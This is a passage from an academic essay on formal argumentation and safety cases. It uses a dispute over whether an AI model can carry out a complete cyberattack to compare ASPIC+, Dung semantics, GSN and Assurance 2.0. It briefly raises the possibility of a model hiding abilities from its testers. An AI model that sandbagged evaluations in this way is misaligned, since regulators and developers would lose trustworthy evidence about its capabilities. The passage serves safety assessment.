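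Necessary support specifies what P depends on, but doesn't require P to have any support at all. If the developer deletes S1 and S2, nothing attacks P, so P is in. Evidential argumentation systems, which Prakken also describes, add the missing requirement. They include a special argument that stands for the outside world, and an argument counts only if a chain of support connects it to that special argument. Some requirement of this kind seems essential for safety cases, since otherwise the easiest way for a developer to protect a claim is to give no support for it.

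Support arrows also look the same whether a claim needs both of its supporters or each is an independent reason for it. In Prakken's example, an argument has two supporters and an objection defeats one of them. If the supporters establish different premises, the argument should fall. If they establish the same premise, it should stand, because the other supporter still provides that premise.

### Giving each claim its own condition

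Brewka and Woltran (2010) introduced abstract dialectical frameworks, which can express that difference. Each node has an acceptance condition, a formula that determines whether the node is acceptable given which of the nodes linked to it are accepted. In an ordinary Dung framework, every node would have the same kind of condition, namely that none of its attackers is accepted.

Suppose P also depends on a side condition K, that the developer will offer the model only through its own servers. The condition for P is:

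```
P  =  S1 AND S2 AND K AND NOT X
```

Only one of the 16 combinations of these four inputs makes P acceptable. Each further defeater adds another "AND NOT" to P's condition. A defeater blocks P only while it is itself accepted, and X has its own acceptance condition. If T is the trial result and R is a reply that the "novices" were in fact professionals, then X = T AND NOT R, so accepting R defeats X and P can be accepted again.

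Now suppose the developer has two independent lines of evidence for S1. E1 is the failure on the 60 tasks, and E2 is the model's failure in a live contest against a defended network. Let U1 and U2 be undercutting objections to each line, and let Z be a report that the model has carried out a complete attack. Then:

```
S1  =  ((E1 AND NOT U1) OR (E2 AND NOT U2)) AND NOT Z
```

U1 removes the first line of evidence, but the second still supports S1. Z defeats S1 however good the tests were. If the developer had written AND instead of OR in this formula, either undercutting objection alone would defeat S1.

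The OR is easy to misuse because two tests often share a fault. If both the tasks and the contest had a ten-minute limit, a single objection undercuts both lines of argument, and the formula must represent this. Prakken, in *Argument Accrual, ASPIC+ and Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, restates a related principle that several reasons for one conclusion can be weaker together than separately, because they may not be independent. A plain OR also adds no extra support when two good tests agree.

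When the graph has no cycles, an assessor can evaluate these conditions from the evidence upwards. For graphs with cycles, Brewka and Woltran generalised Dung's standard semantics, but for stable and preferred semantics they restricted the result to frameworks in which each link acts as a support or an attack. Both conditions above meet this restriction. A condition such as "exactly one of the two operators holds the key" would not, because giving the second operator a key satisfies the condition if the first has none but violates it if the first already has one.

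The drawback is that somebody has to write every condition by hand. The formula for P records that X blocks P but not why, and nobody can check the formula against the content of X.

### Building arguments from premises and rules

Structured argumentation derives attacks from the contents of the arguments. ASPIC+, a widely used framework of this kind, grew out of the European research project ASPIC. In an early account of ASPIC+, *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, Prakken (2009) says that Dung's framework alone is usually too abstract to model actual reasoning. In ASPIC+, the user supplies premises, rules and, optionally, preferences. The framework's definitions determine which arguments can be built from these and which arguments attack each other, and Dung's semantics determines which arguments stand.

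Arguers can attack ordinary premises but not axioms. The 2009 version also has assumptions, against which every attack succeeds, and issues, which make an argument unacceptable until another argument supports them. Assumptions and issues seem well suited to safety cases. The developer takes a GSN assumption for granted, so it should be abandoned when someone gives a reason against it. An undeveloped goal can naturally be treated as an issue.

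Rules are either strict or defeasible. A strict rule, written with →, guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true. A defeasible rule, written with ⇒, gives a reason to accept its conclusion but may have exceptions. Each defeasible rule can have a name, so that other arguments can conclude that the rule doesn't apply.

An argument is then a tree. A premise by itself is the smallest argument, and applying a rule to the conclusions of existing arguments makes a larger one. The smaller arguments inside it are its subarguments. An attack on a subargument is also an attack on every argument that contains it, so this structure provides the necessary support that a safety decomposition needs.

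The three attacks in ASPIC+ correspond closely to the three kinds of defeater:

| Attack | What the attacker concludes | Example against the 60 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The opposite of a conclusion that a defeasible rule produced | Another laboratory saw the model complete an attack |
| Undercutting | That a named defeasible rule doesn't apply | The tasks had a ten-minute limit |
| Undermining | The opposite of a premise that isn't an axiom | On 14 tasks the test machine never started |

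Which type of attack an objection counts as depends partly on how much of the argument the developer writes out. If the log is a premise, an objection to its reliability is an undermining attack. If the developer adds an argument that the log is reliable, based on how the logging software works, the same objection may become a rebuttal of that argument's conclusion.

### Strict steps and how to object to them

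ASPIC+ doesn't allow an attack on a strict step or on its conclusion. Strict steps are supposed to guarantee their conclusions when their premises are true, so an objector who thinks the conclusion is false must also think that something it was derived from is false, and has to attack that instead.

This matters for the argument from the 60 tasks, because the developer can make its main step strict by adding a premise:

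```
g2   The model solved none of the 60 tasks.
j1   A model able to carry out a complete attack would have
     solved at least one of the 60 tasks.
g2, j1  ->  The model cannot carry out a complete attack alone.
```

The step is now logically valid, but the argument is no stronger than before. Someone who noticed the ten-minute limit can no longer undercut the step and must instead attack j1. An undercutting attack always succeeds, but an attack on an ordinary premise fails if assessors rank the premise above the objection. A developer could therefore make the weakest part of the argument harder to defeat just by rewording it, unless j1 is classified as an assumption.

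The other laboratory's report also has to attack indirectly, because it can't rebut the conclusion of a strict step. The reviewer therefore needs a reversed form of the rule, under which j1 is false if the model can carry out an attack and solved none of the tasks. ASPIC+ users normally add such reversed rules, called transpositions, for every strict rule. Without them, the developer's argument attacks the laboratory's report, but the report can't attack back.

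### Preferences

When two conclusions clash, the user can rank the arguments, but the result depends on which arguments are compared. Suppose a reviewer's argument against S2 is stronger than the developer's argument for S2 but, on the chosen ranking, weaker than the developer's full argument for P, which includes S2. If a framework compares only whole arguments, the reviewer's argument would defeat the argument for S2 but not the argument for P, so the framework would accept P after rejecting part of the argument for it. Prakken shows that this error can occur in frameworks that add preferences without taking account of the arguments' internal structure. ASPIC+ compares the reviewer's argument with the argument for S2 in both cases, so the argument for P is defeated too.

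The user also needs a way to rank whole arguments from rankings of their parts, and Prakken discusses two. Under the weakest-link principle, an argument's rank depends on all its uncertain premises and rules, whereas under the last-link principle it depends mainly on the last defeasible rules used.

He illustrates the difference with two disputes of the same form. In the first, someone born in Scotland is presumably Scottish and so presumably likes whisky, but the person loves fitness and so presumably doesn't. If the step from birthplace to nationality is the least certain, that doubt should weaken the whole argument that the person likes whisky, as it does under the weakest-link principle. In the second, someone snores in a library, which counts as misbehaviour, and a rule denies access to people who misbehave. But the snorer is a professor, and another rule forbids denying access to professors.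 The main conflict is between the two access rules, so the last-link principle seems better.

Most of a safety case concerns what a system can or will do, and the weakest-link principle suits such claims. The decision to release may rest on rules more like those in the library example, such as a policy that certain test results require a delay. A safety case that contains both would need to specify which principle applies to each part.

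### Consistency and closure

Prakken lists four properties, proposed by Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud, that the accepted arguments ought to have:

- **Closure under subarguments:** anyone who accepts an argument also accepts all its parts.
- **Strict closure:** anything that follows by strict rules from accepted conclusions is also an accepted conclusion.
- **Direct consistency:** no two accepted conclusions contradict each other.
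- **Indirect consistency:** no contradiction follows from the accepted conclusions by strict rules.

The earlier transcript example failed on the last of these because its three statements conflict only together. In ASPIC+, we can write a strict rule that if a model produces 1,000 transcripts a day and staff can read 100, then staff don't read every transcript. With the rule's transpositions, any two statements produce an argument against the third. If all three are ordinary premises of equal strength, there are three preferred extensions, each containing two of the statements, and the grounded extension contains none of them.

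Without the transpositions, the framework can accept contradictory conclusions. Suppose the user supplies only the original rule, and assessors trust the other two statements less than the statement that staff read every transcript. The argument that staff don't read everything then doesn't defeat the statement that they do. That statement can't attack the argument in return, because the argument's conclusion came from a strict rule, so the framework accepts both.

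ASPIC+ satisfies closure under subarguments and strict closure automatically. Modgil and Prakken proved that it also satisfies both consistency properties if the strict rules include their transpositions, the axioms don't contradict each other, and the ranking of arguments meets some reasonable conditions. These guarantees are probably the best reason to prefer ASPIC+ to a hand-drawn graph.

In classical logic, a contradiction implies everything. If the strict rules include all of classical logic, two engineers' contradictory statements about a log can be used to build an argument against any claim in the safety case, however unrelated. Under some rankings, their disagreement can keep other claims out of the grounded extension. Prakken describes a variant that prevents this by applying strict rules only to consistent sets of statements and never chaining those rules. A safety case probably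 needs only a few strict rules about its own subject, so the simplest precaution is to write those and leave out the rest of classical logic.

### Translating a diagram into ASPIC+

A GSN or CAE diagram can be translated as follows.

1. Write each goal or claim as a full sentence that is either true or false.
2. Write each solution or piece of evidence as a premise that states what the evidence records.
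3. Turn each strategy or argument node into a rule. If the claim needs all its subclaims, write one rule with all of them as premises. If the subclaims are alternatives, write a separate rule for each.
4. Mark a rule as strict only if its conclusion could not be false while its premises were true. Mark every other rule as defeasible and name it.
5. Ask what else has to be true for each rule to work, and add the answers as premises.
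6. Give each premise a type: axiom, ordinary premise, assumption or issue.
7. Write each defeater as an argument with its own premises, ending in the opposite of a particular premise or conclusion, or in the statement that a named rule doesn't apply.
8. Rank the arguments where conclusions clash, record the reasons, and compute the labels.

Here is argument A after steps 1 to 6:

```
p1   The log records 60 completed runs and no solved task.   ordinary
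p2   The log is about the model that will be released.       assumption
p3   The 60 tasks sample the steps of a complete attack.     assumption

r1   p1          =>  g2   The model failed all 60 tasks.
r2   g2, p2, p3  =>  g1   The model cannot carry out a complete
                          cyberattack alone.
```

The original diagram had no node for p2, and p3 appeared only in the wording of the strategy. Justification J1, that a capable model would have solved at least one task, is now rule r2. Both r1 and r2 are defeasible because a log can omit a solved task and a capable model can fail a test.

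Step 7 adds the other three arguments:

```
b1   The testers used basic prompts and no tools.            ordinary
c1   A version fine-tuned to do its best also failed.        ordinary
d1   The fine-tuning was brief.                              ordinary

r3   b1  =>  u         The tests missed some of the model's ability.
r4   u   =>  not r2
r5   c1  =>  not u
r6   d1  =>  not r5
```

B is the argument that runs from b1 through u to "not r2", and it undercuts A. C rebuts B at u, and D undercuts C. But the part of B whose conclusion is u also rebuts C, because their conclusions contradict each other. The earlier graph had only the attack from C to B, which relied on the unstated assumption that C was the stronger argument.

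That assumption matters before the reviewer raises D. A is in if assessors rank C above B's case for u, and undecided under grounded semantics if they rank the two equally. Once D is added, C is out, B is in and A is out under either ranking. The subargument for g2 stays in throughout, which is correct because the model did fail the tasks, regardless of what the failures prove.

### What the translation loses and what it invents

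Context nodes don't fit well into a structure of premises and rules. C1 defines "alone" as having no human help after the first instruction. This definition isn't a reason to believe g1, so it doesn't belong among the premises, and the translator has to build it into the wording. If another branch of the case uses "alone" for a model whose user supplies passwords, and the translator gives both sentences the same symbol, the rules will join them without warning.

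The same problem affects every sentence. Once the claim that the model can't carry out a complete cyberattack is labelled g1, the formal system contains nothing about models or cyberattacks. It finds a conflict only between statements that the user has marked as conflicting, either by writing one as the negation of the other or by declaring them incompatible. A reviewer's statement that the model "compromised the test domain" doesn't attack g1 until somebody decides that this amounts to a complete cyberattack. Much of the skilled work in reviewing a safety case goes into such decisions.

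The translator also has to supply details that the original argument leaves out. Two competent people could easily write different hidden premises for r2, disagree about which rules are strict, or rank the evidence differently. In the core GSN notation, two arrows below a goal look the same whether the goal needs both subgoals or only one, so the translator must find out which the developer meant. Making these choices explicit may be more useful than the computation. They can also change the verdict, which is a good reason for the developer and the reviewer to agree on the translation before anyone computes a label.

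The idea of applying such systems to safety engineering dates back to at least March 1999. In *A General Architecture for a Formal Argumentation Framework*, a talk at the University of Edinburgh, Carbogim extended a framework by Robert Kowalski and Francesca Toni to describe how arguments change over time, and demonstrated the extension on an example from a standard safety engineering reference text. The announcement of the talk includes neither the example nor the result, so it gives little evidence of how well the idea worked.

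### Does abstract support correspond to anything?

Bipolar frameworks let users draw support arrows directly, which is tempting given the work a translation takes. The main criticism is that it may be impossible to build real arguments that match the drawing.

Andrea Cohen and colleagues tested this in 2018, as Prakken reports. They identified four ways in which one ASPIC+ argument can support another:

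- It is a subargument of the other.
- It has the same conclusion.
- It concludes one of the other's premises.
- It reaches one of the other's intermediate conclusions.

They then compared each with three standard treatments of support: necessary, deductive and a mixture called general support. A treatment passed if its extra attacks left the extensions of the ASPIC+ arguments unchanged. Of the twelve pairings, only the pairing of necessary support with subarguments passed in full. Prakken found another match in his paper on accrual. It is for arguments with the same conclusion, in a version of ASPIC+ that weighs such arguments together.

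Some drawings match no set of arguments. Müller, Vesic and Yun (2026), in *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation*, give an example in which one argument supports two others, whose premises are t and not-t, but doesn't support a fourth. To support both, its conclusion would have to be a contradiction. A contradiction implies everything, so the argument would have to support the fourth as well. Readers can't see this problem in the drawing until someone writes down the conclusions.

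*Modelling Support Relations between Arguments* recommends combining a supporter and the argument it supports into one larger argument, even when different people put them forward. *On validating theories of abstract argumentation frameworks* concludes that the standard theory of bipolar frameworks has still largely not been validated as a theory of rational argument. In *Revisiting Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Modgil is more sympathetic to such extensions and regards many of them as abstractions of how people reason and debate. Modgil also argues that users can write out the extra relations as explicit statements and return to an ordinary Dung framework.

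The criticism seems right, but it matters less for safety cases than for free-form debates. In a safety decomposition, the argument for a subclaim is part of the argument for its parent claim, and this is the one relationship that passed Cohen's test in standard ASPIC+. A tool could therefore show reviewers a simple graph with necessary support, provided it derived the arrows from written premises and rules.

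### Doubt without a counterargument

A reviewer may doubt that the 60 tasks sample the steps of a complete attack, yet have no evidence that they don't. Under every complete semantics, an unattacked argument is labelled *in*, so this reviewer must either accept A or invent an objection.

Müller and colleagues offer a third option, in which an argument is a set of premises and a conclusion, and a set of accepted arguments supports another argument if it contains all of that argument's premises. People may reject an argument they could defend, as long as they haven't already accepted its premises. In one of their examples, someone argues that a violin is a Stradivarius because Alex says so. A listener who suspects that Alex never said it can reject the argument without producing a counterargument.

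Müller and colleagues define two versions of the rule for people who have accepted all of an argument's premises. Under strong coherence, they must accept the argument unless they have also accepted information that undercuts it. Under weak coherence, they may reject it if they can't defend it against some attack. Unlike strong coherence, weak coherence lets someone accept that Clara says Anne-Sophie owns the violin, but suspend judgement about who owns it because Diego names somebody else.

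The framework is attractive for safety cases because it formally records a reviewer's "I'm not convinced". But it lets people doubt any premise they can't infer from what they already accept, and it has no criterion for when a doubt is reasonable. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it difficult to force anyone to accept anything, and suggest setting apart a common ground that everyone must accept.

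Their version of support is also awkward for this purpose. Accepting premises can commit someone to a conclusion, but accepting an argument never commits anyone to the arguments that support it. A listener may accept that the violin is expensive because it is a Stradivarius, while rejecting the only argument that it is one. An assessor who treated P and S2 this way would approve the release while rejecting the evidence for half of it.

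The issue premises in the 2009 version of ASPIC+ look more suitable for a regulator. If the regulator classifies p3 as an issue, A is unacceptable until the developer argues that the tasks sample the steps of an attack, and no reviewer has to claim evidence against p3 that they don't have. The regulator can also publish in advance which kinds of premise need backing, so that the developer's burden doesn't depend on how sceptical a particular reviewer is.

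## How safety engineers already handle defeaters, compared with Dung

Safety engineers developed their own methods for recording a doubt and tracing what it affects, with almost no contact with formal argumentation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, report that more than 1,000 articles available online from the journal *Argumentation* contain no reference to assurance or safety cases. They found only one example of assurance work drawing on argumentation research, by Yuan and Kelly, who applied common patterns of everyday argument to assurance.

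The three main methods for handling defeaters are the dialectic extension of GSN, eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0. They mostly agree with Dung's theory in simple disputes, but differ from it on how to treat claims that nobody has questioned and on what it takes to answer an objection.

### The dialectic extension of GSN

Version 3 of the GSN standard, from May 2021, added notation for dialectic, which means testing an argument by challenging it. Users can now draw objections on the diagram itself. *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) connects the new notation with criticisms of bias in safety cases by Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft.

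The extension adds a dashed "challenges" arrow and a cross that marks something as defeated. The arrow starts from a goal (a counter-claim) or a solution (counter-evidence). It can point to any element or relationship in the diagram, including another challenge. The first three arguments of the hacking dispute could look like this:

```
STRATEGY S1     Argue from failure on tasks that sample the steps
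                of an attack.
GOAL CG1        The testers did not draw out the model's full ability.
  challenges      S1
SOLUTION CSn1   Log of failures by a version fine-tuned to do its best.
  challenges      CG1
```

In the worked example from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, a challenge defeats its target as soon as someone draws it, so S1 gets a cross when CG1 challenges it. When CSn1 defeats CG1, the author moves the cross to CG1, and S1 becomes valid again. Argumentation theorists call this reinstatement. If there are no cycles, the procedure gives the same verdicts on the challenged items as Dung's labelling. The working group also allows a process in which a challenge only records a doubt that somebody still has to resolve.

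The standard doesn't allow loops in a GSN structure. If that rule covers challenges, users can't draw C and D attacking each other. They would first have to decide which is stronger.

The standard also uses Pollock's terms in an unusual way. A goal that challenges something "rebuts" it, and a solution that challenges something "undercuts" it, whatever the target is. A test result that contradicts a claim therefore counts as undercutting, although in Pollock's sense it rebuts the claim. The working group acknowledges that different parts of the standard use these terms differently, and plans to resolve the inconsistency in the next version.

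What a challenge targets matters more to a reviewer than what the challenge is called. The working group warns that people easily challenge valid evidence when they actually object to the inference. Someone would make this mistake by challenging the log of the 60 tests because each task had a ten-minute limit. If a goal has several subgoals and no strategy node, the reviewer has to insert a strategy before challenging the inference, because the notation treats the combined step from the subgoals to the goal as indivisible.

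When part of a safety case is defeated, the working group leaves experts to judge how this affects the rest. In one of its examples, an expert decides that a goal is still true although the strategy beneath it has failed, so the goal needs new support. In another, a goal loses one of its three supporting goals and is still supported by the other two, but the argument for it is weaker.

An expert can tell these situations apart even though the arrows look the same, which is a good reason not to automate the step in GSN. But two experts could get different results from the same diagram. The working group accepts this and suggests that authors write down their reasons. The extension therefore has attacks and reinstatement but no rule for working out what else fails, which is the harder part in a case with hundreds of claims.

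### Eliminative argumentation

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein) asks how much confidence to place in an assurance case's conclusion. Its answer adapts an idea from Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that people can establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt", so it grows as people eliminate doubts.

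*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) divides an eliminative argument into claims, evidence, inference rules, defeaters and argument terminators. The person building the argument records doubts about each claim, rule and piece of evidence as defeaters, answers them, and then looks for doubts about the answers. A branch can end with the terminator "Assumed OK" if the answer to a defeater is obvious.

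Carnegie Mellon University's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) applies the method to a mathematical proof that a system has some property P. The inference rule is that if no counterexample exists, the system has P. One undermining defeater is that the proof has a bug. Two undercutting defeaters apply even if the proof is correct. The proof may concern a property Q that isn't equivalent to P, or the model it uses may not match the real system.

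Eliminative argumentation differs most from Dung's theory in how it treats claims that nobody has questioned. Suppose no one has examined one claim, while reviewers have raised ten serious doubts about another and the developer has eliminated all ten. Dung's theory accepts both claims. On Goodenough's account, only the second warrants any confidence, because people have to identify sources of doubt before they can remove them. This addresses one of the main dangers of grounded semantics, which is that it accepts claims nobody has examined.

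It only partly deals with the danger, because confidence now depends on the list of doubts. A developer could list ten trivial ones and eliminate them in an afternoon, and no calculation can determine how many important doubts are missing.

Some evidence suggests that the method helps people find problems. BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for cars and other devices, reported that its eliminative assurance case uncovered more than twenty problems that the company had previously missed. In one case, programmers changed their code after a review but didn't always republish the results of the automated code analysis. Some programmers had been concerned about this for a while, but had no way to report such a minor worry until the method gave them one. Still, this is the company's own account, and a fresh look by some other method might have found many of the same problems. Bloomfield,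 Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, cite further reports of success on real systems, including the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider.

### The rules of Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter successor to CAE, allows only five kinds of argument step. Each step supports a parent claim with subclaims or evidence, and may have a sideclaim stating a condition the step depends on, such as that the subclaims cover every case. Reasoning steps are supposed to be deductive, so that the parent must be true if the subclaims and the sideclaim are. They therefore resemble the strict rules of ASPIC+, except that reviewers can attack them directly.

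A defeater can point to any node. Until someone investigates it, it is a doubt, and its text can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". People have to judge whether a defeater bears on its target, because the software doesn't interpret the sentences.

Every claim, including the claim in a defeater, is true, false or unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues give these rules:

| Item | Value |
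|---|---|
| Assumption | True |
| Claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
| Claim that rests on a separate case | The value of that case's top claim; unsupported if there is none |
| Claim about what the evidence records | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim about what the evidence means | True if the evidence strongly favours it, false if the evidence strongly contradicts it, otherwise unsupported |
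| Claim that rests on other claims | True if all the subclaims and any sideclaim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Target of an ordinary defeater | Unaffected if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |
| Target of an exact defeater | The opposite of the defeater's value; unsupported if the defeater is unsupported |
| Defeater accepted as a residual risk | False |

A claim about what the evidence means is unsupported unless the claim beneath it and any sideclaim are true. Assessors can judge how strongly the evidence favours such a claim by using confirmation measures, which compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

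An ordinary defeater gives a reason to question its target. Both can be true, so the defeater leaves its target unsupported rather than false. The ten-minute limit is an example. A single ordinary defeater is enough to leave a claim unsupported, however strong the arguments beneath that claim are. If the defeater points to a step or a piece of evidence, the claim left unsupported is that node's parent.

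An exact defeater, which the user must declare as exact, is the negation of its target. For example, "the model can carry out a complete attack" negates "the model cannot carry out a complete attack". The target must be a claim or defeater with no supporting argument, and the rules ignore any that is present. An exact defeater therefore replaces the argument for its target, whereas a rebuttal in ASPIC+ competes with that argument. Users can also build eliminative arguments by attaching the exact defeater "the system is unsafe" to the claim "the system is safe" and then trying to refute the defeater.

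### Why false doesn't pass upward

Suppose a developer argues that if a model solved none of the 60 tasks, and the tasks sample the steps of an attack, then the model can't carry out a complete attack. Someone then finds that the model solved one easy task. The subclaim that it solved none is now false, but concluding that the model can carry out a complete attack would be denying the antecedent, the fallacy of inferring "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A".

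The parent claim therefore becomes unsupported. Logically, there is an exception when the subclaims are equivalent to the parent and not merely sufficient for it. The rules ignore this exception because the software can't recognise it, and Bloomfield and colleagues advise authors to use an exact defeater instead. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, only contradicting evidence or an exact defeater can make a claim false.

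### When one subclaim is enough

Decomposition normally joins the subclaims with "and". Bloomfield and colleagues think this is right even where "or" looks natural. Their example is a system with two redundant parts, either of which is enough for safety. The developer has to show that the system is safe in three cases: when only the first part works, when only the second works, and when both work. "Or" would let the developer argue just one of these cases, but nobody knows in advance which part will be working, and the two could interfere with each other when both are.

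They make the same objection to offering assessors two alternative arguments for one claim. If "or" joins the arguments, the developer can finish one and neglect the other. This is a fair point about the developer's incentives, but joining them with "and" has a drawback too. If a model has failed both the 60 tasks and a live contest, a doubt about the tasks would leave the claim unsupported even though the doubt doesn't affect the contest result. The developer would have to remove the tasks from the case before anyone could see that the claim still stands.

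Bloomfield and colleagues allow subclaims to be joined by "or" in two places. One is a reusable template, where each system will use only one of the options. The other is an argument that something is wrong, because a single fault is enough to make a system unsafe. The parent claim in such a disjunctive decomposition is true if at least one subclaim is true and the sideclaim, if there is one, is also true. Otherwise the parent claim is unsupported.

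Their main example combines these rules. An electrician installs a light and argues that it is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. A sideclaim states that these are the only cases to consider. A reviewer attaches an ordinary defeater to the sideclaim, objecting that each part may work now but fail soon. The electrician has evidence that the bulb is an LED, which makes an exact defeater ("the bulb has a long life") true and the worry about the bulb false. Nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, so those worries are unsupported. This leaves the reviewer's defeater unsupported, and therefore also the sideclaim and the claim that the light is OK.

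That seems right, since nobody has answered the reviewer yet. But if the electrician then refutes the worries about the switch and the wiring, all three worries are false, and the defeater should be false too. Under the written rule it stays unsupported, because a disjunctive decomposition without a true subclaim is never false, so the light still can't be judged OK.

The same gap affects any eliminative argument that lists the ways a system could be unsafe and refutes each one. A simple repair would make the parent claim false when every subclaim is false and a sideclaim confirms that the list is complete. When Bloomfield and colleagues wrote the rules, their tool, Clarissa/ASCE, didn't yet support reasoning with false claims, so the problem may not have shown up in use.

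### Three cases compared

The hacking dispute is the easiest place to compare this with Dung. A is the claim that the model can't carry out a cyberattack, and we can assume the support for A is sound. B is the objection that the testers didn't draw out the model's full ability, and C is a reply to B. B is an ordinary defeater throughout.

| Situation | Claim in A under Assurance 2.0 | A under grounded semantics |
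|---|---|---|
| B is a bare doubt | Unsupported | Out |
| B has a sound argument behind it | Unsupported | Out |
| C, an ordinary defeater, successfully attacks B | Unsupported | In |
| C, an exact defeater, successfully attacks B | True | In |
| Assessors accept B as a residual risk | True | Out, unless someone adds an argument against B |

If a Dung graph represents a reviewer's unsupported doubt about argument A as an ordinary argument attacking A, then A is out, just as it would be if the reviewer had proved the point.

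B models a doubt better if it attacks itself as well as A, because both are then undecided. Any larger argument built on A is also undecided, just as every claim above an unsupported claim is unsupported. If an accepted argument later defeats B, B is out and A is accepted again.

The imitation works for grounded semantics but not for stable semantics. It also represents the reviewer as contradicting themselves, when they have only said that something may be missing. The issue premises of early ASPIC+ express this doubt more naturally, as a demand for support.

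**A sustained defeater.** If investigation shows that B is right, Assurance 2.0 makes A's claim unsupported and Dung's theory labels A out. These results are similar, since neither means that the claim is false. However, Assurance 2.0 also makes a claim unsupported when nobody has finished investigating the defeater, whereas Dung's labels distinguish the two cases. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and advise checking the defeater's value. If the defeater is true, the developer has to revise the argument or the system, and if it is unsupported, somebody has to finish the investigation.

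**A refuted defeater.** Suppose C is an ordinary defeater with a sound argument behind it. Under Dung's theory, C is in, B is out and A is in again. Under the summary rules of Assurance 2.0:

1. C is true.
2. C is an ordinary defeater, so its target, B, becomes unsupported.
3. B is not false, so A's claim stays unsupported.

The original claim, A, doesn't return. Yet in their introduction, Bloomfield and colleagues say that a good second-level defeater refutes the first-level one, which then plays no part in interpreting the main case. Bloomfield and Rushby say the same. On this informal account A would return, as it does for Dung, which conflicts with the description in which A doesn't return.

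Bloomfield and colleagues translate the rules into a logic program, a set of if-then rules that a computer can run, and their translation follows the stricter version. Such a program can express "not B" in two ways. Strong negation requires a proof that B is false, while weak negation requires only that there be no proof of B. They use strong negation for defeaters. With weak negation, C would restore A by leaving B unproved, but a bare doubt is also unproved, so it would have no effect on A. A single choice of negation therefore can't both restore A in the way they describe and let bare doubts count against it, as they want.

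Under the written rules, an exact defeater can restore A only if it targets B itself. If it targets a subclaim beneath B, that subclaim becomes false, but B only becomes unsupported, because the rules don't propagate false upward. Evidence against B must likewise contradict B's own claim. As a practical alternative, Bloomfield and Rushby mention that users who are satisfied with the answer can mark the defeater as "addressed" by hand.

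This strictness has some merit. If a developer shows only that the reviewer's reasons for B were bad, the testers may still have missed some of the model's ability. Dung's theory reinstates A anyway, which is too permissive, whereas the strict rule requires the developer to show that B is false.

The drawback is that doubts are easier to raise than to remove. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, expects "nuisance" defeaters to become easier to dismiss as a case nears completion, because its authors will already have answered similar ones. That is plausible for aircraft software, where engineers have decades of experience with what goes wrong, but less so for a new kind of AI model. Recording where each doubt came from would help distinguish doubts based on incidents from hypothetical ones. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a template for describing defeaters, has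 a field for this, but the rules above treat both kinds of doubt the same way.

### Residual doubt

No safety case can eliminate every doubt, and Assurance 2.0 lets authors explicitly record those that remain. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system designed to withstand two faults. Experience suggests that this is enough, but a third fault could occur. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to attach a defeater to the relevant step and accept it openly, with a justification that the risk is tolerable, rather than simply assume that a third fault won't happen.

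They sort these doubts into three levels:

- **Significant:** the doubt by itself poses a risk above the threshold for concern. It can't count as residual, so the developer has to eliminate or reduce it.
- **Minor:** the doubt is below the threshold, but many like it could exceed the threshold together. Ten might be acceptable and 100 not.
- **Negligible:** even many doubts of this kind stay below the threshold together.

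Automated code analysis shows why the middle level matters. It often produces warnings that people have to check by hand. One mistaken check may do little harm, but hundreds could leave enough bugs in the code to cause failures unacceptably often.

This fills part of the gap in Dung's theory, which has no account of when a remaining doubt is tolerable. The logical value alone doesn't improve on Dung, because the calculation treats an accepted residual doubt as false, just like a refuted one, so a claim with ten tolerated doubts gets the same value as a claim with none. It helps that the tool also reports how many doubts there are at each level and that assessors are supposed to examine their combined effect. *Certus* (2025), a language for calculating confidence, goes further and treats the credibility of each defeater as a matter of degree.

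Somebody still has to set the threshold and estimate the risks. For now, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend best-efforts expert review. Experts can estimate how often a third fault occurs from the history of similar equipment, but they have much less evidence for judging whether a new model hid an ability from its testers.

### Does a finished case leave anything for Dung to do?

Bloomfield and Rushby describe Dung's theory and the three labels, and conclude that they "do not find any direct application for its methods", though they credit the field with the useful idea that an argument can be in or out. They object that the theory is meant to work out which of several competing arguments to accept, whereas a finished safety case shouldn't contain unresolved contradictions, though it may contain gaps in knowledge.

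In Assurance 2.0, an active defeater only marks a part of the case that is still open, and nobody should draw any conclusion from the case until the defeater is resolved. Bloomfield and colleagues quote their colleague Shankar, who says an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate". If the defeater turns out to be right, the developer changes the argument or the system, and if it is wrong, it stays on the diagram as a comment for later readers.

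This rests on Rushby's view that belief in safety should be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change it. Rushby discusses a well-known puzzle for this standard, in which we see someone who looks just like Tom Grabit steal a library book and conclude that Tom stole it. Tom's mother says that he is away and that his identical twin is in the library, which would defeat our belief. But she has dementia, there is no twin, and Tom did steal the book. Philosophers therefore revised the standard to require only that a belief have no *undefeated* defeaters. Rushby worries that this invites an infinite regress, and leaves the problem to epistemology. Dung's definitions solve this problem. In a finite graph, the grounded labelling specifies exactly which defeaters are undefeated, and the calculation always stops.

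Bloomfield and Rushby are right about a large class of objections. If a reviewer finds that the test machine never started on 14 tasks, the developer should rerun those tasks rather than calculate whether the safety claim still holds without them.

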